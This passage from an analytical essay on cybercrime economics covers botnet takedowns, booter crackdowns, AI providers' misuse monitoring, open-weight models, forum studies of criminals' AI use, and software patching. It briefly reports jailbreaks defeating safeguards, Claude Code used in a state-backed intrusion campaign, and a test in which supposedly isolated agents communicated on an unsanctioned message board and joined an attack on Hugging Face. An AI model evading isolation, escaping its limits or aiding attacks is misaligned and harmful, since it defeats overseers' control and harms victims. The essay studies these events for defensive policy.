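With b = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the infected share settles at 20%.

Now suppose that police clean half of the infected machines in one day. The infected share drops to 10%, but neither rate has changed, so it climbs back towards 20% and passes 18% after about 22 weeks. The takedown spares many people for several months but changes nothing in the long run. A small but lasting increase in the cleaning rate, g, does more. Raising g to 0.45 permanently halves the infected share, and raising it above 0.5 ends the outbreak, because owners then clean machines faster than the infection can spread.

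The infection recovers faster when the difference between the two rates is larger. If b were 5 and g were 4, the infected share would still settle at 20%, but it would recover from the same takedown in about two weeks. A single takedown therefore does little harm to criminals who can replace their losses quickly.

AI could raise the infection rate, b. If b rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and the cleaning rate, g, stayed the same, the infected share would settle at 33% rather than 20%. Owners could bring it back to 20% by raising g to 0.48.

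The model leaves out a lot, including that criminals change their methods after a raid and that many takedowns cut the operator off from the infected machines without cleaning them.

### Spam and Emotet

On 11 November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after seeing a Washington Post investigation of its customers. Six major botnets had their control servers there, so their infected machines stopped receiving commands. Spam fell by 70%, according to Google's review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam was back at its old volume by the second half of March, about four months later.

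Many people probably saw their spam fall by less than 70%. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Simple filters had already been catching much of the spam that disappeared. One filter, which rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist, had blocked as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but blocked around 50,000 a day after McColo was disconnected.

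Spam recovered faster after later disconnections. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that it recovered within a month of the closure of another hosting company, 3FN, in 2009. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that spam fell by 38% when Real Host in Latvia went offline that August, but by Google's count it recovered in two days. After the McColo disconnection, Google had suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or holding some capacity back, so that losing one host would hurt them less.

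Defenders then concentrated on the botnets themselves, but destroying a botnet can leave the spam trade almost untouched. *Spamcraft*, by Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues, reports that Storm, the botnet Kanich and colleagues infiltrated, had already fallen silent in September 2008 when its hosting went offline. In early 2010, security companies and governments shut down or crippled several more botnets. Spam fell by 12% that quarter but was still 6% above its level a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost a botnet bought, rented or built another.

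The action against Emotet went further, because police removed the infections as well as the servers. Emotet spread by email and let its operators install other malware on victims' computers. Police took over its servers in January 2021 and used them in April to uninstall it from every infected machine, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. In the epidemic model, an infection that has been eliminated returns only if someone reintroduces it. In November 2021, computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot, began installing Emotet again. TrickBot had survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point. Dark Reading's *Emotet Is Back and More Dangerous Than Before* reports that Emotet soon returned to at least half its former volume.

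Emotet stayed quiet for almost ten months after the takedown, much longer than the lull that followed McColo's. But some of that silence may have been voluntary, since Unit 42, a security research group, notes that Emotet had already taken a break of more than five months in 2020.

### Rented denial-of-service attacks

The best measurements of the effects of crackdowns come from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10–20 a month, often to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) counted attacks with decoy machines that booters unknowingly used in their floods, then compared the weekly totals with those expected from the season and existing trend. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to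 several datasets on a later crackdown.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains and arrest several operators, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
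| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | – |

Closing a place where buyers and sellers met had the longest-lasting effect. The Webstresser action also caused a 146% rise in attacks on the Netherlands, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led it.

In December 2022 police took about half of the working booters offline. Of the 48 services they seized, 25 returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks nevertheless recovered within weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived, and new small ones opened. The seizures may also have had less effect than the table suggests, because attacks often dip around Christmas.

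A much cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown to people in the UK who searched for booters, warning that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK stopped growing, while growth in attacks on the United States sped up by more than a quarter. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, and the effect disappeared shortly after they ended. In the model, the adverts temporarily lowered b by discouraging new customers.

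### Operation Endgame

Police have since moved closer to continuous pressure. Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024, targets the programs that give ransomware groups their first access to a network. These programs install other malware or steal passwords.

| Phase | Malware targeted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader and others | Over 100 servers, over 2,000 domains, four arrests |
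| May 2025 | DanaBot, TrickBot, Qakbot and four others | About 300 servers |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers, one arrest |
| June 2026 | Amadey, StealC, SocGholish | Over 300 servers, more than €41 million frozen |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains, 681 hacked websites cleaned |

The figures come mainly from Fortune (2024), Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025), heise online's *Operation Endgame 3*, Witts's *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (2026), and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

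Some malware keeps returning after takedowns. TrickBot was on the 2025 list more than four years after the first attempt to disrupt it. DanaBot had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. StealC lost servers in June 2026, and police found another 102 to dismantle five months later.

Counts of seized servers measure what police did rather than how much crime they prevented. Ransomware groups listed a record number of victims in the quarter after the June phase of Operation Endgame, so any benefit is hard to see in the totals, though there could have been even more victims without it. Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation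 Endgame*. Repeating that count for two weeks in autumn would be a better test of whether the June seizures had a lasting effect.

### Machines, people and reputations

Servers and domain names are the easiest things for criminals to replace, but replacing them repeatedly is dull work. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues drew on interviews with people who run booters and found that tedious upkeep leads to burnout, and that some operators then close their services. This may partly explain why 23 of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 never came back.

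Arrests remove people whose skills are harder to replace, but police often can't reach offenders in Russia. An arrest can also send the offender's customers to a competitor, and for some offenders the risk makes the crime more exciting or raises their status. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases. Police have also begun to pursue buyers. After the first phase of Operation Endgame, they used a seized database to find botnet customers, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

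Police can also damage the trust between criminals, as they did with LockBit. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) supports this approach in theory, with a model in which making delivery unreliable reduces sellers' earnings even if some goods still arrive. The National Crime Agency tried something similar by setting up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive about a week after their peak. But Vu and colleagues also found more fear of arrest on a hacking forum than five years earlier, so the combined campaign may have affected attitudes more than the number of attacks.

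### AI providers as a new control point

Closing a site devoted to AI misuse can displace the activity, as closing a booter does. Mr. Deepfakes, a major site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in 2025. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other sites and found lasting increases in posts and requests for such images. They concluded that most of the activity had moved elsewhere.

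The company behind a hosted AI model has more control than the police had over that site, because every request passes through its own computers. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and use separate filters to check what goes in and comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on the model because refusals work badly when a harmful request looks like an innocent one. Monitoring can partly solve this, because the company can look at thousands of requests together and may see that a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to a break-in. It can then ban the account, and identity checks make it harder for the banned user to open another.

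The value of a ban depends on how soon it comes and what a new account costs. Thomas and colleagues found phone-verified Google accounts selling for at most 50 cents each. If an AI provider's accounts cost 50 cents and the provider banned each one after 1,000 phishing emails, bans would add a twentieth of a cent to the cost of each email. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $20 and the ban came after 100 emails, bans would add 20 cents per email. That is more than the roughly 16 cents an AI-written email could earn against a good spam filter at the highest conversion rate considered earlier. Without the filter, the average email earned $1.72, so bans alone would not stop the business.

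Monitoring has to find a small amount of abuse in a huge amount of ordinary use. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives an example from distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another's. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this through more than 3 million exchanges with Claude. For comparison, OpenAI was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025. A few hundred questions from one malware author would be even harder to find.

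### What the companies have caught

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish accounts of misuse they have found. In the best-known case, Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts and warning the victims. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

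The case shows that monitoring can detect an attack that refusals failed to prevent. It is weaker evidence that monitoring catches most attacks, because this one was conspicuous. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Most were adding AI to methods they already used, and OpenAI had not seen its models give them new kinds of attack. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. The following month, Google described a newer kind of malware that queries an AI model while it runs. Russian military hackers had used one of these programs against Ukraine. It got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Google could not have blocked the program's requests to Qwen, though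 the company hosting the model could have.

All three reports date from autumn 2025 and concern models well behind today's, so OpenAI's finding about new kinds of attack may no longer hold. A company can also report only the misuse it has found, so if the number of banned networks doubles, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved.

An outside check could separate the two. Suppose investigators working for victims identified 50 attacks that had used a company's model, and the company had already banned the attackers in 30 of them. If those cases were typical, the company's detection rate would be about 60%. None of the three reports gives such a figure, and it would not cover attacks that used models outside the company's control.

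### The gap left by open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor or ban them, or take the model back. The user can leave out the filters and alter the model. Safeguards on hosted models therefore protect most when those models can do things that open-weight models can't.

According to Rescorla, the best open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by six months to a year. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, and two recent ones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, have matched closed models on some tasks. The estimate of the gap comes from an index that combines many tests, so the gap may be much smaller for a particular criminal use.

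If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, an open-weight model would have it too 6 to 12 months later. That is long enough to fix a widely used program and distribute the fix, if defenders get early access to the closed model. But if a hospital needs two years to replace a vulnerable system, attackers using open-weight models could exploit that system for the last 12 to 18 months.

Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open-weight releases. Rescorla thinks this would not stop misuse, because capable models are already widely available and criminals would ignore the restrictions. He is surely right about abilities those models already have, but the argument is weaker for abilities no open-weight model has yet, since nobody can download a model its developer has not released. Restricting future releases would, however, need cooperation from China, where the leading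 open-weight developers are.

### Who safeguards stop

Rescorla argues against relying on safeguards because they are imperfect even on hosted models, where attackers and defenders are in an arms race. Sophisticated users who fail there can switch to open-weight models, which are already good enough for many attacks. They have to supply their own computing power and accept slightly worse results, but neither would seriously hinder a well-funded group. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he would put the main defences downstream, for example by repairing software and controlling the materials needed for chemical and biological weapons.

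This shows that safeguards can't stop everyone. But the amount of misuse also depends on how many people will bother to find an alternative, and in older markets many did not. When PayPal closed the accounts of booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. vDOS probably stayed profitable, but it lost most of those customers even though a determined person could have switched in an afternoon. The seized booters that returned under new names also lost most of their visitors.

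Rescorla accepts a version of this point for fake sexual images. He expects that mainstream platforms could greatly reduce the volume by enforcing their rules, though specialised sites and open-weight models would remain. When xAI built its image generator, Grok, into the social network X without effective restrictions, users made explicit images of real people on a large scale. Posts on criminal forums also suggest that safeguards hinder less skilled offenders.

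Safeguards should therefore do more to reduce common, low-value abuse than to stop a capable group planning one large attack. They could become less effective against common abuse if criminals start selling easy access to unrestricted models, as booter services did with denial-of-service attacks. Those sellers would need servers, payments and a reputation, so police could act against them, but the history of booters suggests that one round of seizures would not be enough.

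## Skills, labour and competition among criminals

A criminal business can stop growing even without police action, because the people who run it may get bored and quit, their suppliers may cheat them, or competitors may reach the victims first. Some of these limits could disappear if AI does the work that criminals find difficult or tedious.

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) compare cybercriminals to the founders of technology start-ups. Both have to find customers and staff and then outgrow their rivals. But criminals can't raise money from investors, so they must fund new ideas from past profits.

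Their account of how a cybercrime grows has six parts. Booters, the websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, illustrate all of them.

1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Online games gave many young people an opponent they wanted to knock offline, and botnets and badly configured servers could supply the traffic.
2. Barriers to entry keep people out. A new booter needs attack capacity, a website and a way to take payments. Some newcomers rent capacity from bigger booters, and one operator told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his came from other sites.
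3. Ways to scale let income grow faster than work. Customers launch the attacks themselves through the website, so each extra customer takes little effort.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth. Servers fail, hosting companies evict booters and PayPal closes their accounts, and somebody has to sort this out every time.
5. Weak defenders leave the business room to grow. A gamer who loses his connection for ten minutes is unlikely to interest the police. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, note that many booters operate openly on the ordinary web.
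6. Saturation sets the final limit. Only so many people want to attack someone, and booters compete for the machines that produce the traffic. If those machines can send 100 gigabits per second in total, ten simultaneous attacks get 10 gigabits each and twenty get only five.

AI should make a crime grow a lot only if it loosens the limit that currently holds it back. An AI system might build a new booter's website in an afternoon, but the owner would still have to compete for customers and traffic.

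### The skills criminals need

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied the website of a gift voucher company. He bought Google adverts so that his copy appeared above the original, and made £6,000 in a week. Police later found that he owned 197 PayPal accounts, which had received £323,000. Although the police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, Collier and Clayton say it was run-of-the-mill, and unusual only because the police solved it.

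Some researchers argue that almost everyone involved in a cybercrime has a reason to exaggerate how clever it was. The criminal wants to look competent, the victim wants to avoid blame and the police want to explain why the case was hard. When the British internet provider TalkTalk lost customer data in 2015, it described its attackers as very smart, but they included teenagers using a method that existed before they were born.

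Collier and Clayton think only a tiny number of people can find new ways to attack computers. Most of the others use other people's tools, and the skills they learn are those of running a small business, including marketing and dealing with customers. If they are right, an AI system that writes code gives most offenders something they could already copy or buy.

Criminals find it hard to get someone to do the upkeep. The booter operators whom Collier and colleagues interviewed spent most of their time on maintenance and administration. This work earned them little respect from other hackers, since users notice it only when the service fails. One former operator said that in running a booter "you learn nothing new". Operators had mostly not automated the work, because they didn't know how.

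The work of maintaining a booter also concentrates the trade in fewer services. A booter that stays online attracts customers, and smaller ones resell its capacity rather than maintain their own. One operator said he couldn't count on his fingers and toes how many other services depended on his. The shortage of people willing to do this dull work therefore also helps police, who can disrupt many services at once by taking down one like his.

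### Why criminals can't easily buy what they lack

An offender who can't do a job himself can try to pay someone else, but the seller may keep the money and do nothing. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio argue that cheating keeps open criminal markets poor. They discuss public chat channels where people offered stolen bank logins for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Someone who could easily empty an account holding $2,000 would not sell the login for $20, so either the money is hard to extract or the seller is a "ripper", a criminal who cheats other criminals.

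Rippers, sellers who take payment and deliver nothing, act as a tax on every purchase. If 30% of sellers are rippers, a buyer spends an average of $143 for each $100 item that arrives. Buyers then offer less, so honest sellers leave and the share of rippers rises. Criminals can avoid this tax by dealing only with people they know. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected closed groups to make most of the money, and open markets to be filled with newcomers and the people who cheat them.

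Some services also never became easy to buy. *Plug and Prey?* tracked eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2017 and found someone selling help with most of the tasks in a cybercrime, but the choice was limited and sales were often modest. It conservatively estimated total revenue over that period at $15 million or more. Cash-out services, which help turn stolen data into money, earned the most. The estimate excludes private deals, which may have been much larger.

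However, distrust has not kept the trade small. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, managers and entrepreneurs, many of them working in firm-like groups. His examples include the ransomware groups DarkSide, which attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and REvil, which attacked the software company Kaseya the same year. Cheating therefore seriously hinders newcomers with no contacts, but well-organised groups have found ways around it.

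### What criminals say about AI

The best evidence on how ordinary cybercriminals use AI comes from Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

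There were too many discussions to read closely, so the researchers sorted them into topics by computer and chose 3,203. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. They used a small AI model to pick the remaining 2,603, which seemed to be about vibe coding. Two researchers analysed the sample, and one of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The random threads were essential. About a fifth of the threads the AI model chose were off topic. The rest were longer and more detailed than the random ones, but they made vibe coding look much more important than it was and left out far more common uses of AI.

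Novices gained little from AI. Many asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but researchers found no significant evidence that these helped beginners learn or build working tools. People claiming to have developed one of these products admitted that it was just an "unrestricted ChatGPT". Beginners who used ordinary chatbots often couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next, and ready-made scripts were easier to use. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot couldn't provide.

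People who could already program found AI useful, mostly for routine work in their day jobs or hobbies. They used it instead of searching for error messages and copying code from other websites. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using it to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better. When one user posted a recipe for disguising malware with the Chinese model DeepSeek, another joked that the result would be easy work for a security analyst.

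Safeguards made AI harder to misuse. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to models they could run themselves, but these were slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can limit large-scale abuse even when a determined person can get around them. Their evidence is reasonable but indirect, because people whose jailbreaks still work have good reason not to post them. The complaints about downloadable models may also be out of date, since the best ones have improved a lot.

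The researchers suggest measuring safeguards more directly, by the price of getting around them. In 2023 one forum member was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. If such services survive, some customers must still find it too hard to make the pictures themselves. A price that fell towards zero would be a warning that the safeguards had stopped working.

### Where AI helped, and why it paid so little

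Criminals made the most use of AI in schemes that were already highly automated and earned very little per attempt. In one, people fill websites with articles, push the sites up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. AI can write the articles, but from 2024 forum members complained that their income was falling. Web users were asking chatbots instead of searching, or reading Google's AI summaries without visiting any site. The spammers produced more pages to make up for earning less from each. They still had to edit the text and release it slowly so that Google wouldn't penalise the site.

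Others used AI to produce e-books or promote worthless cryptocurrencies. These schemes often made only a few hundred dollars a week and still involved a lot of copying, pasting and editing.

Romance fraudsters found more uses for AI. Some used it to write to many victims at once, while others used cloned voices and faked pictures to make a few conversations more convincing. One described answering messages in a cloned voice and sending a photograph with the victim's name in it as proof of identity. In exceptional cases, he made live video calls with a faked face.

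But forum members also thought AI was shrinking their market. They said lonely people were talking to chatbots instead, and those who remained had become more suspicious of automated messages. Some recommended fewer, more personal conversations at a higher price. In late 2023 one member reflected the general mood by predicting, with invented figures, that if 5,000 people on the forum tried to make money from an AI-generated model, 4,995 would fail.

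Voice cloning and faked video did not appear to have transformed fraud against companies. The forums contained little on this beyond discussion of news reports, although professional gangs may be using these methods without talking about them there.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. The last seven months account for about 44% of these, though additions to the archive may explain part of the increase. The researchers read another 575 threads closely.

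From January, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly used it for ordinary software that a criminal business needs. Beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and a growing number of users complained that AI-written programs were hard to maintain. A typical poster announced a project he had finished with AI, then couldn't find anyone to pay for it. Rippers also began selling access to Claude that they did not have.

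The researchers defined two scenarios before looking at the evidence. In the milder one, "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and basic administration, but the trade keeps its existing structure. Skilled criminals get somewhat more done. More beginners may join and flood the market with poor products they don't understand.

In the "stand-alone complex" scenario, named after the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, AI agents would do most of a gang's work. One person could buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and let it run. People would still have some work to do, because the tools would break and platforms would try to block them. Offenders would also compete harder for victims, servers and infected machines.

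By mid-2026 the evidence was much closer to the vibercrime scenario. The researchers saw "glimmers" of the other scenario among people who run large networks of fake accounts and websites and now try to get chatbots to recommend their products.

### AI at each stage of fraud

A study of Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit, also found that criminals discussed AI much more than they appeared to use it to take money. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities between February 2018 and January 2026, assigned each community to a stage of fraud, and counted the posts and comments that mentioned AI products or related terms.

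| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

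Only eight of the 1,102 mentions were about the execution and extraction stages. The first about execution appeared 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first about extraction after 27 months.

The contrast is partly due to size, because these two communities produced less than 5% of the posts and comments. Even so, if their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the acquisition, technique and identity stages, there would have been about 25 mentions, clearly more than the actual eight. But the count can't show how many people use AI, because a launderer who asks a chatbot to write a letter to his bank has no reason to mention it.

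Sundriyal and colleagues also found that most members specialise narrowly. About 72% posted about only one stage of fraud, and only 89 of 50,761 accounts were active in all three later stages, from forged documents to laundering, and in at least one earlier stage. If few people can handle a whole fraud alone, an AI agent that covered the missing stages could be worth a lot to a specialist. However, posting about a stage is only a rough sign of being able to do it.

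### Who is missing from the forums

These studies cover forums that anyone can join, so they offer little evidence about closed gangs and government hackers. If Herley and Florêncio are right, this gap is serious, because the most profitable criminals should be avoiding open markets. For example, Anthropic learned through its own monitoring, rather than from a forum, about the lone extortionist and the Chinese group that used Claude.

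Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming the trade, people would be selling AI tools and guides to using them. Criminals have usually sold what they learned, and they had every reason to advertise a successful AI product. This is a good argument about malware and booters, which already have large markets.

The lack of a criminal market is weaker evidence that AI agents don't work for criminals than it is for other tools, because someone who can tell an agent what to do may not need to buy a tool or a guide. Hughes and colleagues found a small example in which forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person, and others told them to use legitimate companies' agents directly. No criminal market for these bots developed, even though people wanted them. That could mean that agents don't work for criminals, or that they work well enough to make sellers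 unnecessary.

The dates also matter because Sundriyal and colleagues' data end in January 2026, just as forum members began to adopt Claude on a large scale, while Hughes and colleagues' end in July 2026. Hughes and colleagues also cite an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools made software developers 19% slower, but that result is too old to tell us much about current agents.

Both studies are good evidence that chatbots did not transform ordinary cybercrime between 2022 and 2025, but they are weak evidence about how agents will affect it.

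### When agents do the dull work

Agents could remove the need for manual upkeep, which coding help did not. Booter operators did this work by hand because they couldn't automate it, but an agent can automate it for someone with no technical skill. Boredom and concern about reputation among hackers, which can put people off the work, don't affect an agent. An operator who would once have given up after a police seizure could tell an agent to rebuild the service.

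Hughes and colleagues saw this beginning in 2026. Before then, there was almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services. By July, forum members were using them mainly for tedious administration and operating fake accounts.

Agents can also work together in large numbers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. This makes it hard to argue that a shortage of skilled, cooperative staff will always keep criminal operations small. But the agents weren't trying to make money, and a criminal would have to get access to such agents and pay for them.

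An offender who has an agent do a job also doesn't have to trust a stranger with it. Suppose he needs five services at $100 each, and 30% of sellers are rippers, who take the money and deliver nothing. He can expect to spend about $714 to get all five. If an agent does three of the jobs, he can expect to spend about $286 on the other two, plus the cost of running the agent. He still has to buy things an agent can't produce, such as infected machines or a bank account in someone else's name, so rippers should do well in those markets.

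Defenders can create new bottlenecks as the old ones disappear. Hughes and colleagues noticed much more discussion in 2026 of renting home internet connections and of phone farms, which are racks of real phones that run fake accounts. Criminals wanted these because platforms had begun to check whether each account came from a genuine device. An AI agent can run a thousand accounts, but if each one needs its own phone, the agent's owner has to buy a thousand phones.

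### Would saturation limit profit or harm?

If AI agents remove the shortage of labour and anyone can join in, competition for victims becomes the main limit. This competition affects profits and harm very differently.

Take a scam that could cost a country's residents at most $1 million a month, however many people tried it. Suppose that A million attempts a month take the share A/(A + 10) of that amount. Ten million attempts take half of it, and each further attempt takes less. The average income per million attempts is

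$1,000,000/(A + 10)

As with spam, offenders keep joining until the revenue from a million attempts falls to the cost of making them. The table uses invented numbers to show the point at which they stop joining.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts a month | Victims' losses | Offenders' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 10 million | $500,000 | None |
| 0.5 cents | 190 million | $950,000 | None |
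| 0.05 cents | 1,990 million | $995,000 | None |

When the cost of an attempt falls from 5 cents to 0.5 cents, attempts rise nineteenfold and losses almost double. When it falls again to 0.05 cents, attempts rise another tenfold but losses hardly change. Saturation eliminates the profit in every case. It also limits losses, but a crime that starts far below the limit can do much more damage before reaching it. Attempts can keep rising without limit, so defenders have to filter more and more of them.

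The website spammers did the same when each page began to earn less. In practice, some offenders would still profit because they have lower costs than the rest or a method nobody else has copied.

The limit on total losses can also rise. Hughes and colleagues point out that better translation could help criminals reach victims in other countries, and that convincing voices could fool people who ignored written scams. Saturation offers little protection against harassment either, since a person who makes fake sexual images to humiliate someone doesn't need to make money.

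Low profits may not drive offenders out if they have no better way to earn money. In this model, the cost of an attempt includes what the offender could have earned elsewhere in the same time, so a fall in legitimate wages increases crime just as cheaper tools do. Forum members complained in 2025 and 2026 that freelance programming work was becoming scarce, and some were combining fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Hughes and colleagues think job losses may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime, if the skilled developers affected turn to fraud.

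## Finding and repairing software flaws faster than they are exploited

Software flaws are still the most common way into a company's network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated in 2025. Defenders can prevent these intrusions by repairing flaws before attackers use them. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it has not yet sped up repairs as much.

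### From discovery to repair

A flaw that an honest person finds usually goes through these steps:

1. The finder tells the software's maker privately.
2. The maker writes a repair, called a patch, and releases it.
3. The flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue, the CVE list.
4. Each user installs the patch.
5. The finder publishes the details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner.

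Attackers can start exploiting a flaw at any point. A flaw they know about before the maker does is called a zero-day. Releasing a patch also helps them, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed, so users who don't install the patch are in more danger than before.

Some repairs never reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where developers have fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version.

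### Why mass attacks used old flaws

Finding a new flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of work. An attacker who used one against a million computers would soon reveal it, and the software's maker would patch it. So it made more sense for attackers to save new flaws for valuable targets and use old ones on everybody else. The Slammer worm of January 2003 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and the Blaster worm that August used one patched less than four weeks earlier.

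Software makers responded by taking the decision away from users. In 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned the firewall on by default and pressed people to accept automatic updates. Web browsers later began updating themselves. Criminals who rented kits such as Blackhole needed visitors with out-of-date browsers, and automatic updates left them with fewer.

Old flaws still matter, though. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, records when it first sees evidence that someone has exploited each one. The table uses counts from its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

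| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) reports that the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 before falling back. The share exploited within a month hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. These figures count flaws rather than attacks, and attackers may have used some flaws before anyone noticed.

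### How long each step takes

Mandiant's figures look much more alarming. On average, flaws were first exploited 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The two sets of figures can both be right. If attackers exploit three flaws ten days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the average is −7 days, even though three of the four were exploited after the patch. Mandiant also sees mostly serious break-ins, where zero-days are probably more common.

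Software users are taking longer to patch flaws. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

Defenders have coped because attackers use so few flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, down from 1.9% a year earlier. If a security team first patches the few flaws that attackers will use, it can leave the rest for later.

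AI does not explain most of this history. Kutscher says the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask who gains if attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can expect to have

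A × (1 − D/N)

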